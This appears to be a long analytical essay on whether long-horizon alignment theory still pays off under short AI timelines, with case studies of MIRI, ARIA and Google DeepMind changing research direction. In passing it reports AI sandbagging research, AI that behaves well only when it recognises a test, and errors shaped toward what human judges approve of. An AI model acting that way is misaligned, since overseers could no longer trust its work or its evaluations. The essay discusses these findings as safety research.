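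| Human work the window is worth | Chance of finishing with no steps done beforehand | With one step done beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2% | 7% |
| 10 years | 56% | 73% |
| 30 years | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Finishing a step early helps most when the window is medium-sized. If the window is tiny, AI probably won't complete the line of research, and if it is huge, AI would complete it without help. Even in the middle row, a step that takes people two years now would take AI about five weeks. A team that expects such a window should consider carefully whether saving that time is worth two years of work.

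Some work can't be sped up, however. People need time to decide whether a definition captures what they mean by trust, and developers need time to apply a result. One reply to Nesov makes the same point about research on ageing, much of which consists of collecting data on very slow processes. Even a small share of such work greatly reduces what the window is worth:

| Share of the work that stays at human speed | 20 times faster for six months | 100 times faster for six months |
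|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 50 years |
| 5% | 5.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 10% | 3.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 20% | 2.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 1 year |

If a fifth of the work stays at human speed, making AI five times faster adds about four months' worth of research. Reducing that share to a tenth adds more than a year's worth, even with the slower AI. People can start reducing it now by settling the questions that only they can settle.

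AI would also speed up its own development, which would bring the deadline closer. Suppose the deadline is three years of ordinary AI progress away. If AI speeds up theory and AI development equally, theorists get three years' worth of work done before the deadline, however large the speed-up. They get more done only if AI speeds up theory more than it speeds up AI development.

AI may speed up theoretical alignment research more than AI development, because theory needs far less computing power for experiments. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to become about ten times as fast to double the pace of AI development. If the deadline were three years away and all researchers became ten times as fast, it would arrive in a year and a half, and theorists could do 15 years' worth of work by then. But if half of their work stayed at human speed, they would manage only 2.7 years' worth,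 slightly less than the three years' worth they would do without AI. In this example, AI helps the theory finish in time only if less than 44% of the work stays at human speed.

### Who would direct the AI?

In the discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, one commenter points out that AI agents will pursue a line of research only if an AI company's leaders choose it or defer to agents that choose it. If those leaders don't respect the research, the preparation will be wasted. The commenter wants researchers to build their credibility and develop a widely accepted account of how the theory would help.

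Another commenter replies that no company stays far ahead for long, so outsiders can use models nearly as good as the best ones. That depends on companies continuing to sell access. Once AI can speed up their own research, companies may keep most of their computing power for themselves. They might also restrict their best models to prevent misuse. If progress accelerates, a model 90 days behind could be much weaker than the best.

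The evidence from 2026 is mixed. PSI is a startup, but it used a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, so its success doesn't show what an outsider could do without a company's cooperation. But Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces once people knew what to ask. He thinks the barrier is often just asking the right question.

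Money looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2025. A small nonprofit could afford $2,000 for a proof, and perhaps $135,000 for a large library. Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. So at least one organisation outside the AI companies intends to direct a lot of AI effort at alignment theory. It also plans to fund some outside research. A team that wants AI to finish its research could write its handover for an organisation like this, instead of hoping that an AI company will notice it.

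### Could anyone trust the results?

Some of Nesov's critics reject the plan because the AI that finishes the work may be misaligned. This matters less for proofs than for most research, since the proof checker Lean can verify a proof regardless of who wrote it. Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking about it, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker. He hopes AI will automate the experimental work first, including tests of how well people and AI can judge conceptual research.

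Slow theoretical research includes proofs, which are among the easiest work to hand to an untrusted AI, and definitions, which are among the hardest. But Carlsmith warns that an AI with its own aims might hold back good research, and a proof checker cannot detect a proof that the AI chose not to write.

AI can also mislead people unintentionally. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, such as judging what a result implies about a future system. Human judgement is systematically wrong on many fuzzy tasks. If developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

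The errors may also be related. Suppose an AI writes ten papers in support of a safety claim, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is at least 20%. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

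This is a particular problem for a theory of trust. If people need the theory to decide whether to rely on an AI researcher, and that AI writes the definitions, they will be judging it by a standard it chose. To avoid this, people have to settle the definitions themselves, or with help from weaker AI they already have good reason to trust. Bowkis and colleagues also name a theoretical understanding of how training generalises as one route to reliable AI researchers. People need this kind of theory before they hand research over to an AI, so they can't leave it for that AI to finish.

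### Would unfinished work help or mislead?

One commenter accepts that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing, but guesses that a near deadline still makes long-term research about ten times less useful. The commenter also worries that agent foundations may be on the wrong track, and that passing it on to AI systems could then entrench bad ideas. People might do better to hand over less material, mostly about methods and how to check results.

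An experiment with AI agents doing research gives this objection some support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of a model. On public benchmarks, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on larger models. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not improve their results.

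The agents in the experiment could test an idea with about half an hour of training and drop it if it scored poorly. An AI looking for a good definition of trust has no such score, so its starting point probably matters more. That makes good notes more useful and bad ones more harmful. Nesov's argument would be much weaker if the finding also held for theory. The finding does suggest that people who can supply a reliable test needn't also supply the method.

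The commenter also asks whether the argument is motivated reasoning, since researchers who have spent years on theory would like a reason to continue. Another commenter calls it "cope". A suspicious motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but a team's choice of work shows whether it believes the argument. Nesov's argument favours work that makes a line of research easier for others to direct, so a team that cites it and then goes on proving special cases as before is using it as an excuse.

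### Should a team wait for faster tools?

The prospect of faster research can also support the opposite conclusion, that people should stop now and start again when the tools are better. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, studied this problem for a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. A faster ship will overtake travellers who leave too early, but travellers who always wait for a better ship will never leave.

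Waiting a year is worthwhile if it shortens the trip by more than a year. If speed grows at a rate of g a year, the best time to leave is when the trip would take 1/g years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result that, with overall growth of 1.4% a year, travellers should leave in about 635 years, when the trip would take 145 years. That fits the formula if speed grows half as fast as the economy, as it would if the 1.4% were growth in available energy.

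Suppose that AI doubles the speed of research every year, and that a line of research would take ten years at today's speed. A team that had to keep the tools it started with would finish soonest by waiting 2.8 years and then working for 1.4, a total of 4.2 years. But researchers can change tools partway through. A team that starts today and adopts each improvement as it arrives will finish in 3.0 years, so waiting never brings the result sooner.

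Postponing the slow research does much less harm if AI tools improve, though. If the team spends the first year on a quick project, it finishes the slow research only two months later. With a mean wait of 3 years until the deadline, a two-month delay lowers the chance of finishing in time by about 6%, compared with 28% for the full year's delay if tools never improved. This is a better argument for doing the quick project first than the claim that slow research has become pointless.

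The argument applies to any work that AI will speed up, including quick projects, so people should do now whatever AI will speed up least. For example, if AI will soon write the code for a better test of whether models resist being switched off, people might put off writing that code and use the time to decide what the test should measure.

Kennedy also warned against waiting for a breakthrough that would beat the known rate of growth, in a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes. Proofs have been getting easier to produce, and a team can reasonably expect that to continue. The team has much less evidence that AI will soon choose the right definitions for a theory of trust, so it shouldn't put off that work in the hope that AI will do it. Funders have begun to face the same choice, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has left some work to future AI.

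### Which human work gains value

Precise problem statements gain the most value if AI systems can finish the research. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of mathematical problems, some of them ambiguous. The mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each one for a public list, according to Quanta Magazine. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved", though people had solved some of them years earlier. A good statement in alignment theory should also come with an argument for what follows if it is true, as Aaronson and Ambainis's did, because otherwise an AI could prove it and nobody would know what to do with the result.

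Writing a clear statement can be a better use of a team's time than proving theorems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a window worth 10 years of work has a 10% chance of going to the team's line of research. If three months spent on a clear statement raise that chance to 20%, the team gains an expected year of research, compared with three months if it had spent the time proving theorems. With a 10-year window, the statement is the better choice if it raises the chance by more than 2.5 percentage points.

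Tests of success become more valuable because they turn part of a fuzzy task into a crisp one. For a theory of trust, a team could list agents that any good definition has to reject, such as one that puts tasks off forever because it trusts its later self without reason. It could also require a proof that at least one agent with limited computing power meets the definition, which would rule out theorems that are true only because no such agent exists. A reply to *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* similarly says that the most important things to hand over are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it can work.

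Records of failed definitions become more valuable too. If a definition failed because it allowed an agent that nobody would want, an AI might propose it again, and Lean's checks would not catch the problem. Records of failed proofs matter less, since an AI can retry the same approach in hours and find out whether it works.

Someone also has to be able to understand the results. People had understood almost none of OpenAI's 372 papers when they came out, but Aaronson is sure that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas once they understood them. Two or three people who know a subject deeply can check whether an AI's theorem answers the question they meant to ask. This is another reason to keep a skeleton team and give its members practice in supervising AI agents.

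Proving precisely stated lemmas, working out special cases and translating proofs into Lean by hand lose value. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes converting a 145-page paper of his into Lean in about 36 hours with AI help. In April he had not expected to be formalising his own papers by the end of the year. People still have a role where others need to build on the result. Avigad and colleagues describe a team that tried to clean up AI-written code for a sphere-packing theorem but found it easier to throw the code away and start again, with plenty of help from AI.

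A team can check whether its handover works before a superhuman AI researcher exists by giving its statements and tests to current models. If a model finds a trivial proof, the definition is probably too loose. If a model refutes the conjecture that a whole line of research depends on, the team may be able to drop that line within days instead of working on it for years.

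## What have research organisations done when time grew short?

Three organisations have explained publicly why they dropped or cut back a line of AI safety research while AI was advancing quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved from alignment research to policy. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) cancelled a machine-learning strand and put the money into mathematical tools. A team at Google DeepMind gave up on fully understanding AI models and took on narrower problems. The organisations gave mixed reasons, not just that the research was too slow for a near deadline.

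### MIRI: from alignment research to policy

MIRI has changed its plans several times. MIRI (2024) recounts in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that its founders set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than humans. They turned to alignment around 2003, after Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that a more intelligent AI would not automatically be more moral. MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, and in 2017 it started a new, mostly unpublished line of research that involved more engineering. The researchers hoped to find a way to build AI that would be easier to align than AI trained by gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment that developers use for today's models.

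In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the research it began in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts into it. He couldn't tell whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. One reason for giving up was that the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left. The verdict covered only this research. Work on theory continued alongside it, and MIRI picked out two new mathematical frameworks as its most interesting public work of the year.

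MIRI had no better project to move to. Its research leaders were pessimistic about most other alignment proposals too, so stopping gave them time to look for something new. Some staff left and others explored different ideas, but some tried to rescue the 2017 research. Soares still had some hope for the theory behind it, but MIRI pointed out that a rescue would take time away from finding a better plan.

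The search didn't produce a research plan that MIRI's leaders believed in. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI had less hope than in 2020 that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article in which Yudkowsky called for a moratorium was *TIME* magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

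The same announcement reported an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers. Their median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years, and their mean was 14.6. One person said 52 years, but most said less than ten.

These forecasts can't explain the decision by themselves. With a constant hazard, a median of 9 years means an average wait of 13 years, which would give the five-step line in the running example a 49% chance of finishing in time. But MIRI's leaders thought the remaining work would take much longer, judging that humanity's understanding of how to align very capable systems was vastly below what the task was likely to require. If each of the five steps took ten years on average instead of two, the chance would be only 6%. This is a rough check, since the poll asked about AGI and not the point of no return, and the leaders who made the decision may have expected less time than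 their staff. Still, it suggests that the leaders' view of the research mattered at least as much as their view of the deadline.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the choice, and MIRI included her dissent in the announcement. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater advantage over other organisations in the longer run. She wanted it to do more experiments and to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support regulation. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from major regulation within one to three years. She based her dissent on MIRI's strengths and the pace of regulation, without claiming that there was more time.

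A reader also objected that conceptual progress can come suddenly. The reader wrote that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped that assumption. On this view, a field that seems stuck may only have the wrong concepts, and the best response is to have more people try unrelated approaches.

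The objection matters because it bears on the number of steps, and a line of research that needs one insight is much more likely to finish before a near deadline than an equally long line with five steps. But the reader's examples are Einstein, Newton and Darwin, and one could as easily list problems on which nobody ever had the insight. Breakthroughs can also look more sudden to the public than to the people who make them, as when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* about twenty years after he thought of natural selection. The reader's better argument is that few people had tried, which makes the lack of results weaker evidence against the whole field.

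### What became of the agent foundations team

The agent foundations researchers stayed at MIRI for about six more months. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that they would leave at the end of the month and continue their work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders had considered refocusing the team, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal status. They decided on a full separation, but praised the team's work.

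In the discussion of MIRI's newsletter (2024), one reader asked why an organisation that wants a pause would drop the research that a pause is supposed to make time for. Someone answering from MIRI's side replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. A further reason, given in the January announcement, is that Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human minds and then leave the problem to smarter people. So even a long delay might not have persuaded them to return to the research.

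The researchers lost a lot of time to the separation. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. A six-month delay while an organisation decides whether a line of research still has time lowers the line's chance of finishing by about 4% if the average wait for the deadline is 13 years, and by 15% if it is 3 years.

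Demski saw one advantage in leaving MIRI. Much of his work there had been secret, and he had come to think that secrecy slowed research by cutting people off from feedback. Another participant in the newsletter discussion at first drafted an open letter against the separation, because they thought theorists should be ready for a period when AI can help with their work. This is close to Nesov's argument. After talking to the team, the participant decided that it would be healthier for the team to have its own institution than to stay in an organisation that had lost hope in the work.

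The team's line of research survived, but without an organisation behind it. According to a later comment, a network called AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received only a relatively small amount, and it still looked as if people would have to apply individually. Demski reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* that grants and donations had paid for his research in 2025 and 2026, and that he was seeking money for 2027. He had worked with four mentees and published two papers. Most of his hope for the future came from a new theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. A 2026 copy of MIRI's team page on Longterm Wiki still lists Eisenstat under research.

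MIRI's new strategy has attracted attention and money, but the international halt it wants has not happened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and MIRI (2025) reports that members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. At the end of 2025, MIRI set out to raise $6 million. According to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026), it raised $3.4 million, its best result ever, and then received gifts of $2.9 million and $10 million. Together these roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research.

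In the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (2025), one MIRI employee gave the personal view that agent foundations had been "a slam dunk at the time", and that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. Both opinions are compatible with dropping the work later, because research that was worth starting when there seemed to be plenty of time can be worth stopping ten years later.

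### ARIA: leaving the work to AI companies

ARIA is a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could run things like power grids under mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would build agreement on using powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that can verify what the AI does.

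The plan had separate strands for the mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In the machine-learning strand, ARIA meant to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to one non-profit organisation that would develop AI able to use the mathematical tools. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

ARIA cancelled that strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director, David Dalrymple, said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He was therefore responding to a trend across four or five models. ARIA now expected that many of the abilities it needed would arrive soon without its help.

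Dalrymple says he had already concluded that ARIA would more likely than not select none of the teams, but it hadn't occurred to him that he could end the process. When he mentioned his conclusion to a colleague and ARIA's chief technology officer, the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it in a call.

Dalrymple already had the information he needed but lacked someone to point out that stopping was possible. This fits the advice that someone other than the founder of a line of research should help decide when to end it. ARIA was also in a much easier position than MIRI, because it was cancelling a grant it had not yet awarded, while MIRI was parting with people who had worked there for years.

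ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools and widened their purpose. The first plan had focused on controlling physical systems, but the tools would now also help people verify software and hardware and audit the work of groups of AI agents. Dalrymple argued that feedback comes faster in information technology, which matters more when there is less time, and that people need better ways to oversee AI as it takes on longer research tasks. ARIA will release the tools openly so that AI companies can train their models on them. For grading a model's work, a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case.

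Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, later took over as director. Her new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds a second reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would aim to make society more resilient instead. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Its programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, explains that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing projects could run to their planned end. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting cybersecurity teams to work in eight-week cycles, with a separate team trying to break what they built.

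Meanwhile, the most theoretical part of the programme continued. Its researchers are looking for one mathematical language that can describe systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Ammann compares this language to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind the database language SQL. She calls this kind of work a long-horizon bet, and expects the most important uses to come from other people after the programme ends.

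The forecast of fast AI progress that led ARIA to cancel its machine learning strand also made the other strand more valuable. A model that ARIA had paid for would have competed with models from much richer companies, whereas a language for stating what a power grid must never do becomes more useful when AI agents can prove things in it.

ARIA's prediction has done well so far, at least for proofs. Within about a year, AI had produced millions of lines of machine-checked proof. But ARIA also needs AI to help experts build accurate mathematical models of real systems, and success at proving theorems is weak evidence that it can. Ammann also warns that relying on other people's models is risky because they may not be reliable or well aligned enough. She lists as an open question whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030.

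### Google DeepMind: problems with a measurable answer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025, the team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up that goal over the previous year. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety and looks for a "proxy task", a test on today's models that gives objective feedback on whether the research is making progress.

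When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising tests. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and didn't need a full understanding of the model.

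The team states two premises. Its main priority is that AGI goes well, and it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. The second premise depends only partly on forecasts. The researchers would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they believe that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps and that people move faster when they can check each one. They also consider AGI within two to five years likely enough that they especially value work that pays off in that period.

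Their experience with sparse autoencoders gave them a more concrete reason. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active "features" that a person might be able to interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping for a way to make any part of a model's activity readable. They judged an autoencoder by how accurately it could reconstruct the original activity from a few features. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and although the scores improved, the researchers couldn't say what a smaller error would let them do.

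The team learned far more when it tried to use the method on specific tasks. It had predicted that detectors built from the method's features would work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features also did poorly at making a model forget chosen information. They were good at uncovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as the fact that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or place. The team cut back this research because the results didn't justify so much of the field's effort, and it doubts it could have confidently concluded this without such tests.

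To avoid another long detour, the team limits open-ended exploration. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there is no sign of progress. Researchers who want to continue without a proxy task may extend the limit once, but the team advises against a second extension. Researchers can still try another approach to the same problem after two weeks on the first, and the team allows more time where feedback is slow.

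A group at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey did well without such limits. Researchers on one of its projects spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is, and eventually found a direction inside the model that seemed to correspond to it. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have failed if the researchers had started from a proxy task. It attributes the group's success to excellent judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that many readers have the same advantages.

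### What carries over to theory

The two-week limit doesn't carry over literally. A step that takes two years on average has only a 2% chance of being completed in any given two weeks. A team that is 40% confident that such a step is achievable should still be 39.5% confident after two weeks without completing it. A limit this short can work for a single attempt, such as one candidate definition of trust that colleagues try to break with counterexamples, but not for a whole line of research.

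The experience with autoencoders is more relevant because reconstruction scores and publishable theorems share a weakness as measures of progress. Researchers can improve scores or prove more theorems for years without showing that their line of research will achieve its purpose. Theorists usually can't test a definition of trust on a current model, but as a proxy task they can check whether the definition rules out a list of agents that it should reject.

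One reader of the Google DeepMind post proposed that researchers working without a proxy task should be able to explain why one is hard to find for their problem and why they expect more work to be worthwhile without it. Another participant called this reasonable but "a high bar". Agent foundations researchers can easily give the first explanation, since the agents they study don't exist yet. The second is much harder, and a good answer would have to name something that the theory has already made clearer.

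The interpretability team could also change problems and keep most of its skills. Its researchers already knew how to work with the internals of models, and better models had given them more interesting behaviour to study. A logician who leaves agent foundations for experiments on current models can use far fewer of their existing skills, so the same argument for switching is weaker.

### Ngo's objection, and the replies

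In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, the researcher Richard Ngo argued against the team's reasoning. He said that people are steered away from important discoveries when they ask how their research will have an impact, where their comparative advantage lies and whether the work will pay off in ten years, because such discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Ngo also thinks that considering only plans with a ten-year payoff creates a sense of scarcity and tension.

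He extended the complaint to most of AI safety, and later clarified that this part was not mainly about interpretability. Everyone seemed to him to have given up. Older researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had at least known what real progress on understanding intelligence would feel like, but he worried that the next generation would abandon that goal without ever having known what it was.

The first reply to Ngo was that many people simply disagree with him about what reduces risk. The respondent argued that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental approaches, and that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, even if nobody could be sure of it beforehand. Ngo then clarified that he wanted less emphasis on work that mainly aims to influence politics or on engineering that makes models safer, and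 more science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He thinks that if engineering succeeds, it will be by luck, whereas we would know in advance that a scientific solution worked. Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were roughly the only areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him.

Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI that now worries people, and is therefore a poor guide to what is good for the world. Ngo answered that AI researchers had paused their efforts to understand cognition when deep learning took over and they began to chase measurable scores. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

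The team had partly anticipated him. They accept that the biggest breakthroughs may come from undirected research and that some of the field should do it, and they disagree among themselves about how much to prioritise it. But they expect too many people to choose such work anyway, because researchers enjoy it. They think recognising great ideas is harder than persevering with them.

Much of this disagreement is about how a field should divide its effort. Newton and Darwin are good evidence that somebody should work without a plan for impact, but they don't show how many people should, and neither of them had a deadline. The team's answer depends on curiosity-driven work being overcrowded. The team admits this is hard to judge for reverse-engineering, and it is almost certainly false for agent foundations, since so few people work on it. The argument for moving the next interpretability researcher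 to practical problems therefore doesn't apply to the last few people working on tiling.

### Who continued or expanded theory

Some funders and researchers expanded their theoretical work over the same period. Examples include ARIA's mathematical strand and the $160 million grant to Resolution, the nonprofit that uses AI agents for alignment research. That grant is larger than ARIA's whole programme. In both cases AI agents are meant to do much of the work, so faster AI progress is part of the reason for doing it.

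Learning-theoretic research, which uses the mathematics of learning to study what AI agents can reliably do, continued elsewhere when MIRI turned away from mathematics. ALTER (2024), an organisation in Israel, reported that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel. Appel and Vanessa Kosoy had developed a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one is considering. It was one of the two frameworks that MIRI singled out in 2020. At the end of 2025, ALTER (2025) reported that it had full funding for its own basic work through most of 2026.

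The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) focused in 2025 on the personas that AI models adopt and on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off. It sought $400,000 to expand its experimental, conceptual and community work in 2026. Conceptual research of this kind isn't always as slow or serial as agent foundations, so its growth is weaker evidence than growth in agent foundations would be that people still want to fund very long research programmes.

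Individuals gave other reasons for continuing. Several people inside and outside MIRI told Demski that, given his skills, he would do better to carry on with roughly what he had been doing than to switch. The unpublished open letter argued for having theorists ready for a period of AI-assisted research. Ngo trusts agent foundations more than most other safety work to do good on balance. These arguments can hold even if the deadline is early, as long as someone has enough time to use the results.

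### Which factor moved in each case

A nearer deadline, disappointing results and a better alternative can each bring a line below its stopping threshold. The organisations gave them different weights:

| Decision | Time left | The research itself | The alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI ends its focus on the 2017 research (2020) | Too short for the pace of the work | Few concrete results | No favoured option, so leaders searched for one |
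| MIRI turns to policy (2024) | AI more capable than some staff expected | Far too slow | Policy looked more promising than before |
| ARIA cancels machine learning (2025) | AI progress faster than expected | Teams still writing proposals | Companies would supply the abilities anyway |
| Google DeepMind leaves reverse-engineering (2025) | A reason, but not a necessary one | Disappointing | Newer models offered better problems |

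Considering whether a later deadline would reverse each decision helps show what drove it. Google DeepMind's team would keep its approach even with 20 years to go. Soares and Yudkowsky would probably not return to agent foundations even after a long pause, given their views on human intelligence. ARIA's decision depends most directly on the pace of AI. If progress had stalled, companies would not have supplied the missing abilities, and the cancelled strand would have had a purpose again.

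None of these organisations dropped theory that it still found promising only because the deadline had moved, so they aren't precedents for a team considering doing so. Its situation would be more like Google DeepMind's if the team had also stopped learning from its own results, and more like ARIA's if the team expected somebody else to finish the work.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same forecast. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post described a common mood in the field, that there is no longer time for the real work and people should do what they can in the time left. The commenter thought, as MIRI did, that people should try to get more time instead, and encouraged interpretability researchers to consider activism and policy.

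### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what MIRI's 2017 research would have produced if it had continued. Soares didn't know why it had failed, and outsiders can't judge it because they have never seen it. Agent foundations allows a partial comparison because some of its researchers carried on. But they had lost their jobs and a good deal of time, so their output since 2024 probably understates what a supported team would have achieved. By losing hope, MIRI may have contributed to the slow progress it predicted.

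Success in the new work doesn't show that an organisation was right to switch, either. A bestseller and record donations show that MIRI can reach the public and raise money, but not whether this reduces risk more than the research would have. Google DeepMind's team believes its new approach has already proved more promising, but it is judging its own decision after about a year, and its main example is another company's work.

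Published cases are also unrepresentative, because a group that dropped a line of research and regretted it, or continued for years without results, has less reason to publish an explanation. One commenter, thanking the interpretability team for its post, wrote that "most people pivot quietly." The cases also aren't fully independent, since these researchers read each other's arguments and watch the same models improve. A mistaken belief about the pace of AI could have influenced all of them.

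ARIA's decision is the easiest to check because it rested on a prediction that AI companies would soon supply certain abilities, and anyone can look at later models to see whether they did. A MIRI employee says the organisation's estimates of whether a project will work out seem "pretty calibrated", but to test that, outsiders would need a list of estimates made before the results were known.
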